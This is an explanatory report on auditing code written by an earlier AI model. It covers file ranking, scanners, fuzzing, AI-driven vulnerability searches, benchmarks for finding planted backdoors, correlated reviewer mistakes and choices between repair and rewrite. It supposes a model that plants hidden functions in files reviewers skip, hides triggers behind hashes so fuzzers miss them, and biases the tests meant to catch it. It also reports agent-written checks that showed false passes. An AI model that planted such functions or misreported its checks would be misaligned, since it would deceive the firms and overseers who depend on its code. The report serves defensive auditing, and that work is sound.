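A simple ranking gives each file one to three points for possible harm and doubles the score if no person has read it. Build scripts, files that handle logins, permissions, payments or encryption, and anything that can run system commands get three points. An unread login file scores six, and an unread help page scores two. At 100 lines per file, one person would need about three months to read the top 1,000 files. The ranking depends on somebody knowing what each file can do, and Knight Capital's staff would probably have put Power Peg near the bottom.

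Static analysis scanners that apply fixed rules, such as Bandit, take well under a minute per repository, according to *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026). The AI agents in that study, which ran on a local server, routinely took one to four hours. At their typical speed of a minute per file, one model would need about a week to check the firm's 10,000 files. The agents also raised many false alarms.

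Most of a scanner's warnings will concern untidy code. Liu and colleagues found that about 4.7% of the warnings in public projects were security issues, and the firm should start with those. One of their examples is a line by Copilot that passed a command through the system shell, which can let an attacker add commands. A scanner can recognise that flaw from the line itself, but it can recognise a missing ownership check only if somebody has written a rule for it.

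A dependency check compares the firm's outside packages with public lists of known flaws. It would catch a copy of the XZ backdoor today, but could not have done so before Andres Freund discovered it. The check should also confirm that every package named in the setup instructions exists, since anyone can publish malware under an unused name.

Fuzzing tests a program with generated inputs. A modern fuzzer randomly changes valid inputs and keeps the results that make the program run code it hadn't run before. It reports inputs that make the program crash or misuse memory. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by August 2023.

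But a fuzzer only tests the code it runs. When Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed 337 changes to 12 projects, they covered on average about 32% of the lines. The main cause of the low coverage was the harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the software. Newer harnesses usually reached almost everything. The firm would have to write its own harnesses, and could start with the files it ranked highest.

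### Theori's audit of 28 applications

AI models can look for flaws that no fixed rule describes. In 2026 the security company Theori used its automated testing product, Xint, to search 28 AI-written applications. Theori sells this kind of testing, so it had a commercial interest in finding many flaws. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 small applications, some from a careful specification and some from a casual request. The other was Gnuboard7, a large website management system that AI had rewritten from old PHP code to make it more secure.

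Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that the scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Merging duplicates left 513 distinct findings, and further checks left 434. The checks removed a quarter of the findings in the small applications but 6% in the large one. It is unclear how strict the checks were, because Xint calls the 434 remaining findings "POC-verified", meaning a proof of concept showed they could be exploited, but also says that nobody ran them as live exploits.

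Access-control flaws, such as the missing check in the invoice feature, made up 11% of the findings in the small applications (22 of 196) and 28% in the rewritten system (66 of 238). Theori suggests that a model can easily add one ownership check but will omit a few when hundreds of entry points need them. This is plausible and a good reason for the firm to examine all 200 functions that fetch customers' records. But Theori examined only one large system, and it differed from the small applications in more than size. The percentages are also shares of the flaws found, so they don't measure how often a model omits the check.

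The most common class overall, at 21%, was missing limits on resource use, such as a page that lets anyone request unlimited records. Exposed secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications. Many of these secrets were default keys that would let an attacker forge a login.

In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Theori's technology chief, Andrew Wesie, says that models still struggle with flaws that require an understanding of the whole system. For example, a model may not be able to tell how many requests a service should accept, because that number often isn't in the code. The code may also lack the rule about who may see which invoices. The firm should write such rules down before asking a model to look for violations.

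### Old flaws in widely used software

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in reporting good results, but Mozilla's decision to fix the flaws suggests they were real.

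Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest that Anthropic initially reported was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed another flaw, in FFmpeg.

Anthropic spent less than $20,000 running the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, and the runs produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. VentureBeat reports that the run that found the flaw cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so a firm should budget for the whole search.

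False-alarm rates depend on the model and the code. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were that serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and told Anthropic that the false-alarm rate was better than human testers'. In its own account, Cloudflare is more critical of AI models in general. It says that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not there are any, and that tentative findings vastly outnumber solid ones, though it considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement.

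None of these figures measures how many flaws the model missed. Measuring that requires code whose flaws are already known. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, reports that the AI reviewer Sashiko caught about half of a set of Linux bugs that human reviewers had missed. A comment is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a long list of findings is complete.

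### The backlog of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it stood as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

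Outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those. The rate may be different for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to serious findings. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were only days old, but Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

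The example firm can move faster, since it controls its own code. Anthropic says that in three weeks its business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. But if the firm searches everything at once, it may end up with a long list of unrepaired weaknesses, which would help any intruder who found it. It would do better to search the highest-ranked files, repair them, and then move down the ranking.

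### Confirming a finding

To confirm a missing ownership check, a tester can create two customers on a test system and try to download the second customer's invoice while logged in as the first. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes a way to automate this. Testers put a long random string somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as the second customer's invoice, and an AI agent tries to retrieve it. If the agent returns the string, the flaw is real. An ordinary program compares the strings, so testers don't have to rely on the agent's own assessment of its findings.

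Models are also getting better at demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview turned known crashes into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice. However, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that the tests left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody has independently repeated them.

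A failed demonstration doesn't prove that a finding is false, because the flaw may appear only during a year-end job or for a customer in Japan. If a planted function requires a secret key, the tester can put their own key into a copy of the software and test that, much as the researchers who studied Juniper's devices did with their own Q.

### Three planted functions among 10,000 files

Methods that work well for accidental flaws can fail badly for planted functions. Suppose that 200 of the firm's 10,000 files contain an accidental flaw and three others each contain a planted function (both counts are invented). The firm's reviewers read files chosen at random and recognise any flaw or planted function in them.

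| Files read | Accidentally flawed files found | Chance of finding any planted function | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | about 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 9,000 | about 180 | 99.9% | 73% |

The 27% chance of finding at least one planted function is 1 − 0.9³, because each of the three has a 90% chance of being outside the sample. The firm would have to read about 9,830 files to have a 95% chance of finding all three.

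Reading the first 1,000 files is well worthwhile for finding accidental flaws. It lets the firm estimate that about 2% of its files are flawed, and because the old model may have repeated its mistakes, the firm can use each flaw it finds to search for similar ones. That search may not work for planted functions, since each may be unlike any other. If an intruder can use any one of the three planted functions, the firm is still exposed after finding two.

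Ranking the files improves the odds of finding planted functions. Suppose each planted function has a 60% chance of being in the 1,000 highest-ranked files, and reviewers recognise half of those they see. The firm then has a 66% chance of finding at least one, compared with 14% if it reviews 1,000 random files. The 60% is a guess, and a model that planned to hide something might choose files that reviewers tend to skip.

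### Why reading and tracing do better than testing

A test can reveal a planted function only if it supplies the trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possibilities. A computer that tries a billion different numbers every second gets through about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Its chance of hitting the trigger is

3.2 × 10¹⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

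and it would need almost 300 years to have an even chance.

This calculation assumes blind guessing. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the program simply compares the input with a stored number, a modern fuzzer can split the comparison into eight single bytes and detect when it has guessed each one. It then needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. But if the program stores only a hash, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original number, a nearly correct guess looks the same as any other wrong guess, and the 0.2% applies.

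A person reading the code can find a backdoor without knowing the input that triggers it. Kokkonis and colleagues give the example of a password check followed by two lines that accept "let_me_in" from any user. Anyone who reads those lines can see the problem. If the lines contained a hash of the password instead, the reader wouldn't know the password but could still see that a second one exists.

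Tracing makes this practical in a large codebase. The firm lists every place where the software does something dangerous, such as running a command, granting administrator rights or opening a connection, then works backwards to find which inputs can lead there. There are far fewer such places than possible inputs.

Tracing can find a backdoor that a search for suspicious words misses. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid a function in the web server lighttpd that ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for suspicious words and found nothing. It then looked for parts of the program that could run commands, found one, traced it back to the web request and reported the backdoor within five minutes of starting.

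In the network program dnsmasq, a similar backdoor ran commands from incoming network messages. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and saw that it ran a command, but decided, without checking where the command came from, that this was probably one of dnsmasq's normal features.

Tracing can also miss things. The XZ backdoor was hidden in compressed test data, so a trace of the source code would have missed it, and the intruder at Juniper mainly changed a constant. The firm should also search the change history for commits that disabled a test or a scanner. The XZ attackers disabled the project's automatic fuzzing, perhaps because it might have drawn attention to their code.

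### How well tools find planted functions

Most tests of vulnerability-finding tools use accidental flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, states that the system was not tested on backdoors planted by an attacker. A few benchmarks separately measure how well tools find planted backdoors.

Kokkonis and colleagues built a benchmark called ROSARUM from seven real backdoors and ten they made themselves. Ordinary fuzzing, which looks for inputs that crash a program, would miss these because a well-made backdoor doesn't cause a crash. Their tool, ROSA, instead watches system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Wrong passwords should all lead to similar system calls, so one that starts a new program stands out. ROSA found all 17 backdoors, in an hour and a half on average,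 and left about seven suspicious behaviours for a person to check. STRINGER, an older tool based on static analysis, found four and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

These results are encouraging for simple backdoors. But ROSA has to trigger a backdoor to detect it, so a cryptographic check like the one in the XZ Utils backdoor could prevent detection.

The same group's newer tool, Lily, compares two versions of a program and reports behaviour that is both new and unusual. In ten-minute runs it detected 90% of backdoors in single commits and 83% in whole releases, with false alarms in 0.2% and 4.3% of runs on harmless changes. But Lily can't detect a backdoor that was already in the code when the firm started using Lily. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a one-time audit with ROSA first. The firm could then use Lily to check the new model's changes.

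BinaryAudit, a benchmark that Grabowski and colleagues built at the software company Quesma, tests whether AI models can find backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. The best model in their first results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, which the researchers had made fairly easy to spot. Across the models, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. A later table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49% with 17% false alarms, and a version of GPT-5.2 at 46% with none. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a model with no false alarms in the table could still have a rate of several percent in wider use. The firm has an easier job because it has the source code. The table omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

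Access to source code doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find and fix hidden flaws. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, researchers sabotaged nine machine-learning projects. The best AI auditor identified the right repair on its first try in 42% of cases, and people assisted by AI did slightly worse.

False alarms are a bigger problem when planted functions are rare. If a model checked each of the firm's 10,000 files with a 49% detection rate and a 17% false alarm rate, it would find one or two of the three planted functions and raise about 1,700 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms. The BinaryAudit rates are for whole programs, so applying them to files is only an illustration, but it shows why the firm needs a quick way to confirm or dismiss each alarm.

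### Will stronger models find everything?

An optimist could argue that the firm should wait for a better model and let it search the whole codebase, and much supports this view. Mythos Preview found flaws that people and fuzzers had missed for decades. The best score on BinaryAudit rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Whatever the old model hid in the code also can't adapt as the models searching for it improve, and the firm can repeat the search every year.

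*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 on the XZ backdoor. Given summaries of the differences between an infected version and an earlier one, GPT-5 correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini described the suspicious behaviour in its own summaries but classified the changes as benign. The backdoor had been public for more than a year by then, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it. The test also used a clean version for comparison, which the firm may not have if the old model wrote a program from the start.

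The optimist's argument that better models will find these flaws is strongest for accidental flaws that break a general rule, such as reading past the end of a file. It is weaker when the right behaviour depends on facts outside the code. No model, however strong, can deduce that a sales partner should not see a customer's invoices if the firm never wrote that down. There is too little evidence to tell how fast detection of functions planted by a skilled author will improve. Waiting is also risky, because a dormant flaw may become active before the better model arrives.

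The less likely a search is to find a planted function, the less a clean result should reassure the firm. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 2% chance that its code contains a planted function, and it searches with a model that would find one 49% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. Running the same model again won't halve it a second time, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. Checking a random sample is even weaker evidence. If the firm's code contained 28 planted functions, a sample of 1,000 files would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

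The firm can measure its detection rate by having a programmer hide ten harmless test functions in a copy of the codebase before the search begins. If the search finds only three of them, finding no other hidden functions is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all ten gives the firm good reason to trust the search for functions of that kind, though a capable model might have hidden its own more skilfully.

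## Choosing who reviews the code and what they may rely on

Any reviewer will miss some flaws, so the firm may want a second reviewer. The second reviewer helps less if it misses the same flaws as the first.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the flaws. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is m². But some flaws are harder to see than others, and the reviewers may have learned from the same material, so a flaw that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

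m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, two independent reviewers would both miss 9% of flaws, or 9 of the firm's 100 serious hidden flaws. At r = 0.5, they would both miss 19.5%, or 19 or 20 of the 100. At r = 1, they would both miss 30%, and the second reviewer would add nothing.

The old model was in effect the first reviewer of its own code, because it presumably corrected the mistakes it noticed. The flaws that remain are the ones it missed. Dividing the formula by m gives the share of those that a new reviewer will miss as well:

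m + r(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this is 65%. So a reviewer that misses 30% of flaws in general could miss about two thirds of those in the inherited code if it tends to miss the same kinds of flaws as the old model.

### Shared mistakes in separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without consulting one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 tests. When the researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs, several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures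 were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

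The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. A majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, so a firm probably can't turn one model into two independent reviewers by giving it different instructions.

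### How alike models' mistakes are

Different models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

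Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a firm that uses the two best models may get less variety than it expects. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, though, since some have one especially tempting wrong answer.

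A majority vote among reviewers can reject correct findings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The firm should therefore not dismiss a finding just because most reviewers disagree with it. It can usually check a reported flaw by demonstrating it, so it can collect every reviewer's findings and test each one.

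### Tests of a second reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 short pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, so both missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. The correlation between their misses (r) was therefore about 0.31.

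Much of the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using another developer's model. Two reviews by the original model found only 64 errors between them. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare two reviews by GPT-5.4 with the mixed pair, the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On code alone, though, the original model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 once false alarms counted against them. The experiment was small, all the material was in Korean, and a program that nobody had checked by hand decided which findings matched a planted error.

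A reviewer that rewrites code can also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version.

| Author of the code | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
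| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13. Both models now have stronger successors, so the ranking is out of date, but a reviewer weaker than the author could still break working code. The firm can limit this risk by asking reviewers to report flaws instead of rewriting the code, and by accepting a repair only if it passes a test that the old version failed.

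These studies make r = 0.5 a plausible working value, but none of them measured it for flaws that an old model had left in a real codebase. The firm can estimate it by planting known flaws in a copy of its code and counting how many both reviewers miss. If they miss different shares, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

With this version, the firm can compare a strong second reviewer that is similar to the first with a weaker one that is less similar. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of the flaws. If the second misses 20% and r = 0.6, 17% of the flaws get past both. With a weaker second reviewer that misses 30% but has r = 0.3, only 15% do.

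### A newer model, another developer's model or a person

| Reviewer | What it knows | What it costs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model of the same family | Programming in general, and probably the old model's habits and tools | Little per file, if the firm may still use the supplier | Mistakes that the old model also couldn't recognise |
| Model from another developer | Programming in general, from partly different training | About the same, plus a second supplier | Mistakes that most models share |
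| Person | The firm's customers, contracts and unwritten rules | About an hour for every 200 lines | Anything there is no time to read, and subtle errors in code that looks right |

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a review added between 12 and 25 cents to the cost of a task. At 25 cents per file, reviewing the example firm's 10,000 files once would cost $2,500. The actual cost would be higher, because a reviewer has to look at other files to understand each one, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of 4,000 hours of a programmer's time.

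A newer model of the same family is a reasonable reviewer if the firm upgraded for better performance, but the wrong choice if the firm dropped the old model out of distrust, because the successor might have the same problem. A model from another developer avoids that worry but may raise extra false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 7% of such reviewers' false alarms were claims that a feature or tool associated with the model that wrote the code did not exist.

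Human reviewers are expensive, and some researchers doubt that they are worth the cost. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace them for routine changes. He writes that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, and that they can't keep up with the volume. AI developers also struggle with volume. People at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*.

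Monperrus offers no new data, and he accepts that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may have the same blind spots. To catch missed defects, he mainly proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents, possibly using different models. But he also worked on a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the repeat found that programs by different agents often fail together. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

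His argument is persuasive for most of the firm's code, because the alternative to an AI review is usually no review at all. It is weaker for permissions and payments, where some of the rules may be known only to the firm's staff. So the firm should have both people and a model from another developer review the files it ranked highest. For the rest, it can use the strongest model it is allowed to and add a second where it can afford one.

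### Tests and descriptions that the old model wrote

An independent reviewer can still reach the old model's conclusions by relying on its tests, comments and change descriptions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, describes how this could happen at a company that develops AI. The analysis uses a method from other safety-critical industries that looks for ways a system can go wrong even when every part works normally.

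They describe a loop they call codebase saturation, in which an agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent reads it as background for its next task. Over months, the agent writes more and more of the tests, documentation and examples of normal code that the company uses to judge later code. If the agent has a consistent bias, the bias ends up in the tests that should reveal it.

Changing models only partly interrupts this loop. The new model may have different biases, but the firm will judge its work by the old model's tests and examples. In the ETH Zurich experiments on copied flaws, which measured one part of the loop, agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that monitoring may be tuned to the old model's behaviour, which would leave a gap when the new one starts.

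They worked from public documents, which describe how companies intend to work, and say they have not confirmed that saturation happens in practice. They also note that the method assumes nobody is deliberately evading the controls, so it can't assess planted functions. The argument is still plausible for the example firm, where nobody has read 800,000 of the lines that now serve as examples.

Carlucci and colleagues also expect that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first will check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. They think even careful reviewers do this, but they did not test it. As a simple precaution, the reviewer can write down what the code should do before reading the explanation.

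*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that very few studies had compared agents' descriptions of their changes with the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) made this comparison using a score for similarity of meaning and found consistently high agreement, which is good evidence that agents usually describe the change they actually made.

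Such a score is less useful for detecting omissions. The description "Lets customers download their old invoices" closely matches the flawed invoice feature because both are about the same thing and neither mentions ownership. In the ETH Zurich experiments, agents seldom warned of a flaw in their final message, although they could often name it when asked. A description is therefore a fair guide to what a change is about, but it is unlikely to reveal the flaws.

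### Code that no person has ever understood

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that a program exists mainly in its makers' understanding, which he called their theory of it. People who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the outside world and why each part is as it is, and they can see how best to change it. Naur thought documents could not fully convey the theory, so he would have expected trouble with a handover even if every description of the code were accurate.

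One of Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team took it over to extend it, with full documentation and advice from the original team. The second team often overlooked what the design already offered and proposed patches that would have weakened it. The original programmers saw this immediately and could suggest simple solutions. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, and that it may be better for a new team to solve the problem afresh than to revive the old program.

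The example firm's unreviewed code never had such a team. There may have been good reasons for the old model's design, but they are lost unless the model recorded them. Programmers who rely on agents may also understand the code less well themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the program without the agent.

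However, the people who asked for the invoice feature still hold part of the theory Naur describes. They know why customers need the feature and who should see what, but not how the code handles it.

The obvious reply to Naur is that a new model can reconstruct the rest. He was thinking of human newcomers, who can't keep a whole program in mind. Monperrus points out that an agent can process a file together with its tests, documentation and the history of every function involved, and can write an explanation on demand. This answers much of Naur's concern about how a program works. If the model writes that a function rounds amounts to two decimal places, the firm can run the function to check.

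The reply is weaker when the firm asks why the code is written as it is, because different intentions can produce the same code. A model could assume that the missing ownership check in the invoice feature is the firm's policy. A stronger model might notice that this is odd, and the most useful thing it could do is ask about it, but the code doesn't contain the answer.

The firm can get around this by dividing the work. For each of the 200 functions that fetch customers' records, the new model writes one plain sentence describing what the function allows, and a person from the business marks it right or wrong. At a minute per sentence, the marking takes under three and a half hours. It also helps to have a model from another developer write its own list, because disagreements between the lists show where the code is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same comment may have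 misled both models.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

Ferris and Bonilla studied a person without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She could not have written the software herself, so she could not realistically control it by reading every line. Separate agents reviewed each change in a fresh session. She then tried the result on a private test version and decided what went into use. The agents had no access to production data.

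The researchers compared the large set of checks the project had accumulated with four public sets of security guidance and rules, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is wide coverage for a project run by one person without formal training, but it doesn't show that each check worked or that the platform was secure.

Several of the checks were faulty. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had run but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor treated a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

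The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had the agents recreate a failure on purpose and confirmed that the test then failed. The example firm could check the old model's tests the same way. If it removes the login check from the invoice feature and the test still passes, the test doesn't detect a missing login check.

The study covered one project and can't show that the method led to fewer flaws. The reviewing agents used the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same flaws it did. But faulty checks that look reassuring are a realistic danger for any firm that inherits an agent's tests and monitors along with its code.

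### Which documents to trust and who signs

The firm doesn't have to discard what the old model wrote, but it should decide what each kind of document can support.

| Inherited material | What the firm may use it for | What to do before relying on it further |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, laws and policies that people wrote | The rules the software must follow | Check that they are still in force |
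| Records of who merged each change, and when | Finding the old model's code | Compare them with the dates when each team used the model |
| Comments and change descriptions | Clues to what the old model was trying to do | Compare them with what the code does |
| Documentation of business rules | A list of questions | Have somebody from the business confirm each rule |
| Tests and their expected results | Noticing when behaviour changes | Work out the expected results again from the rules, and break the code to see whether the test fails |
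| The old model's reviews and security checks | A list of places it examined | Repeat the important ones with another reviewer |
| Reports from monitors | A reason to look more closely when they show a failure | Check the outcome directly, for example by restoring a backup |

Working out expected results again is the most laborious task on this list, so the firm should begin with the tests for its highest-ranked files. Whoever does it should work from the rules without seeing the old answers, which they may otherwise just confirm.

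For those files, someone who runs the business area should sign that the rules are right, and a programmer should sign that the evidence shows the code follows them. A model can prepare the evidence for both, but the firm can't hold it responsible if the evidence is wrong. Each signature should cover a specific claim, such as "a customer can open only their own invoices, and the test fails if we remove the ownership check". Neither person should sign a general statement that the code is safe, because nobody has checked that much.

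Nobody can honestly sign in this way for hundreds of thousands of lines. For the lower-ranked files, a manager can openly accept the remaining risk by signing a list of what models have checked and what no person has read. If nobody will sign for a file that handles payments or permissions, the firm should repair or replace it.

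## Repairing or rewriting the code and the tools that build it

When the firm finds a serious flaw, or a file nobody will vouch for, it has four choices. It can repair the code in place. It can isolate the code, leaving it unchanged but restricting what it can access. It can port the code, translating it into another language or structure while trying to keep its behaviour. Or it can rebuild, writing new code from a statement of what the software should do, without copying the old code.

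| Choice | Cost | What it removes | What it may carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | Hours for each flaw | Flaws that somebody has found | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Isolate | Days for each component, and often some speed | Nothing, but it limits the harm | The whole component, including any wrong results it produces |
| Port | About 15 to 31 cents a line for AI use in two recent projects, plus people's time | Kinds of flaw that the new language rules out | Missing rules, covert functions and old data files |
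| Rebuild | Writing the statement, the code and new tests | Everything in the old text | Errors in the statement, and mistakes that both models make |

Repair is the obvious choice for the invoice feature. A programmer keeps the two-customer demonstration that confirmed the flaw as a permanent test, adds the ownership check and reruns the test. An even better repair puts the check in one shared function that all 200 record-fetching functions and any new ones must use, so that nobody can forget to include it.

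Isolation suits code that does a narrow job. Since 2021 Mozilla has run several of Firefox's libraries, including its spelling checker, in a sandbox called RLBox. Code in the sandbox can use only its own memory, and Firefox checks the values it returns before relying on them. The example firm could similarly isolate a converter that turns uploaded pictures into thumbnails, since the converter needs neither a network connection nor the customer database. A function planted there could spoil a picture but couldn't send out customer data. Isolation does little for login code, because that code decides who gets in.

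### The traditional advice against rewriting

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting code from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make", using the browser maker Netscape as his example. As Danjou explains in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Spolsky's point was that old code contains a fix for every odd case customers ran into, and a rewrite throws those fixes away.

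Rewrites also used to take far too long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 months or more because the company keeps adding features to the old version and the new one never catches up.

Coding agents have greatly reduced the delay. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently rewritten large parts of their software or are doing so. It argues that rewriting suits agents because the existing program serves as the specification, but concedes that agents miss the program's hidden behaviour. Spolsky's main objection to a rebuild therefore still holds.

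Danjou thinks the objection never applied to ports, because a port keeps the old behaviour and the old tests. His company, Mergify, moved its command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, in more than forty merged changes. A model wrote most of the Rust, which Danjou can't write himself.

Peter Naur gave nearly the opposite advice to Spolsky's, because he thought the valuable knowledge was in the programmers rather than the code. On either view, the example firm has less to lose by rewriting, because no team ever understood its unreviewed code and that code has had at most 18 months to collect fixes. But unlike Danjou, a firm that distrusts the old model has a reason to be wary of ports, because a port keeps the old behaviour, which the firm may not want.

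### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in presenting the result well, but he also lists what went wrong.

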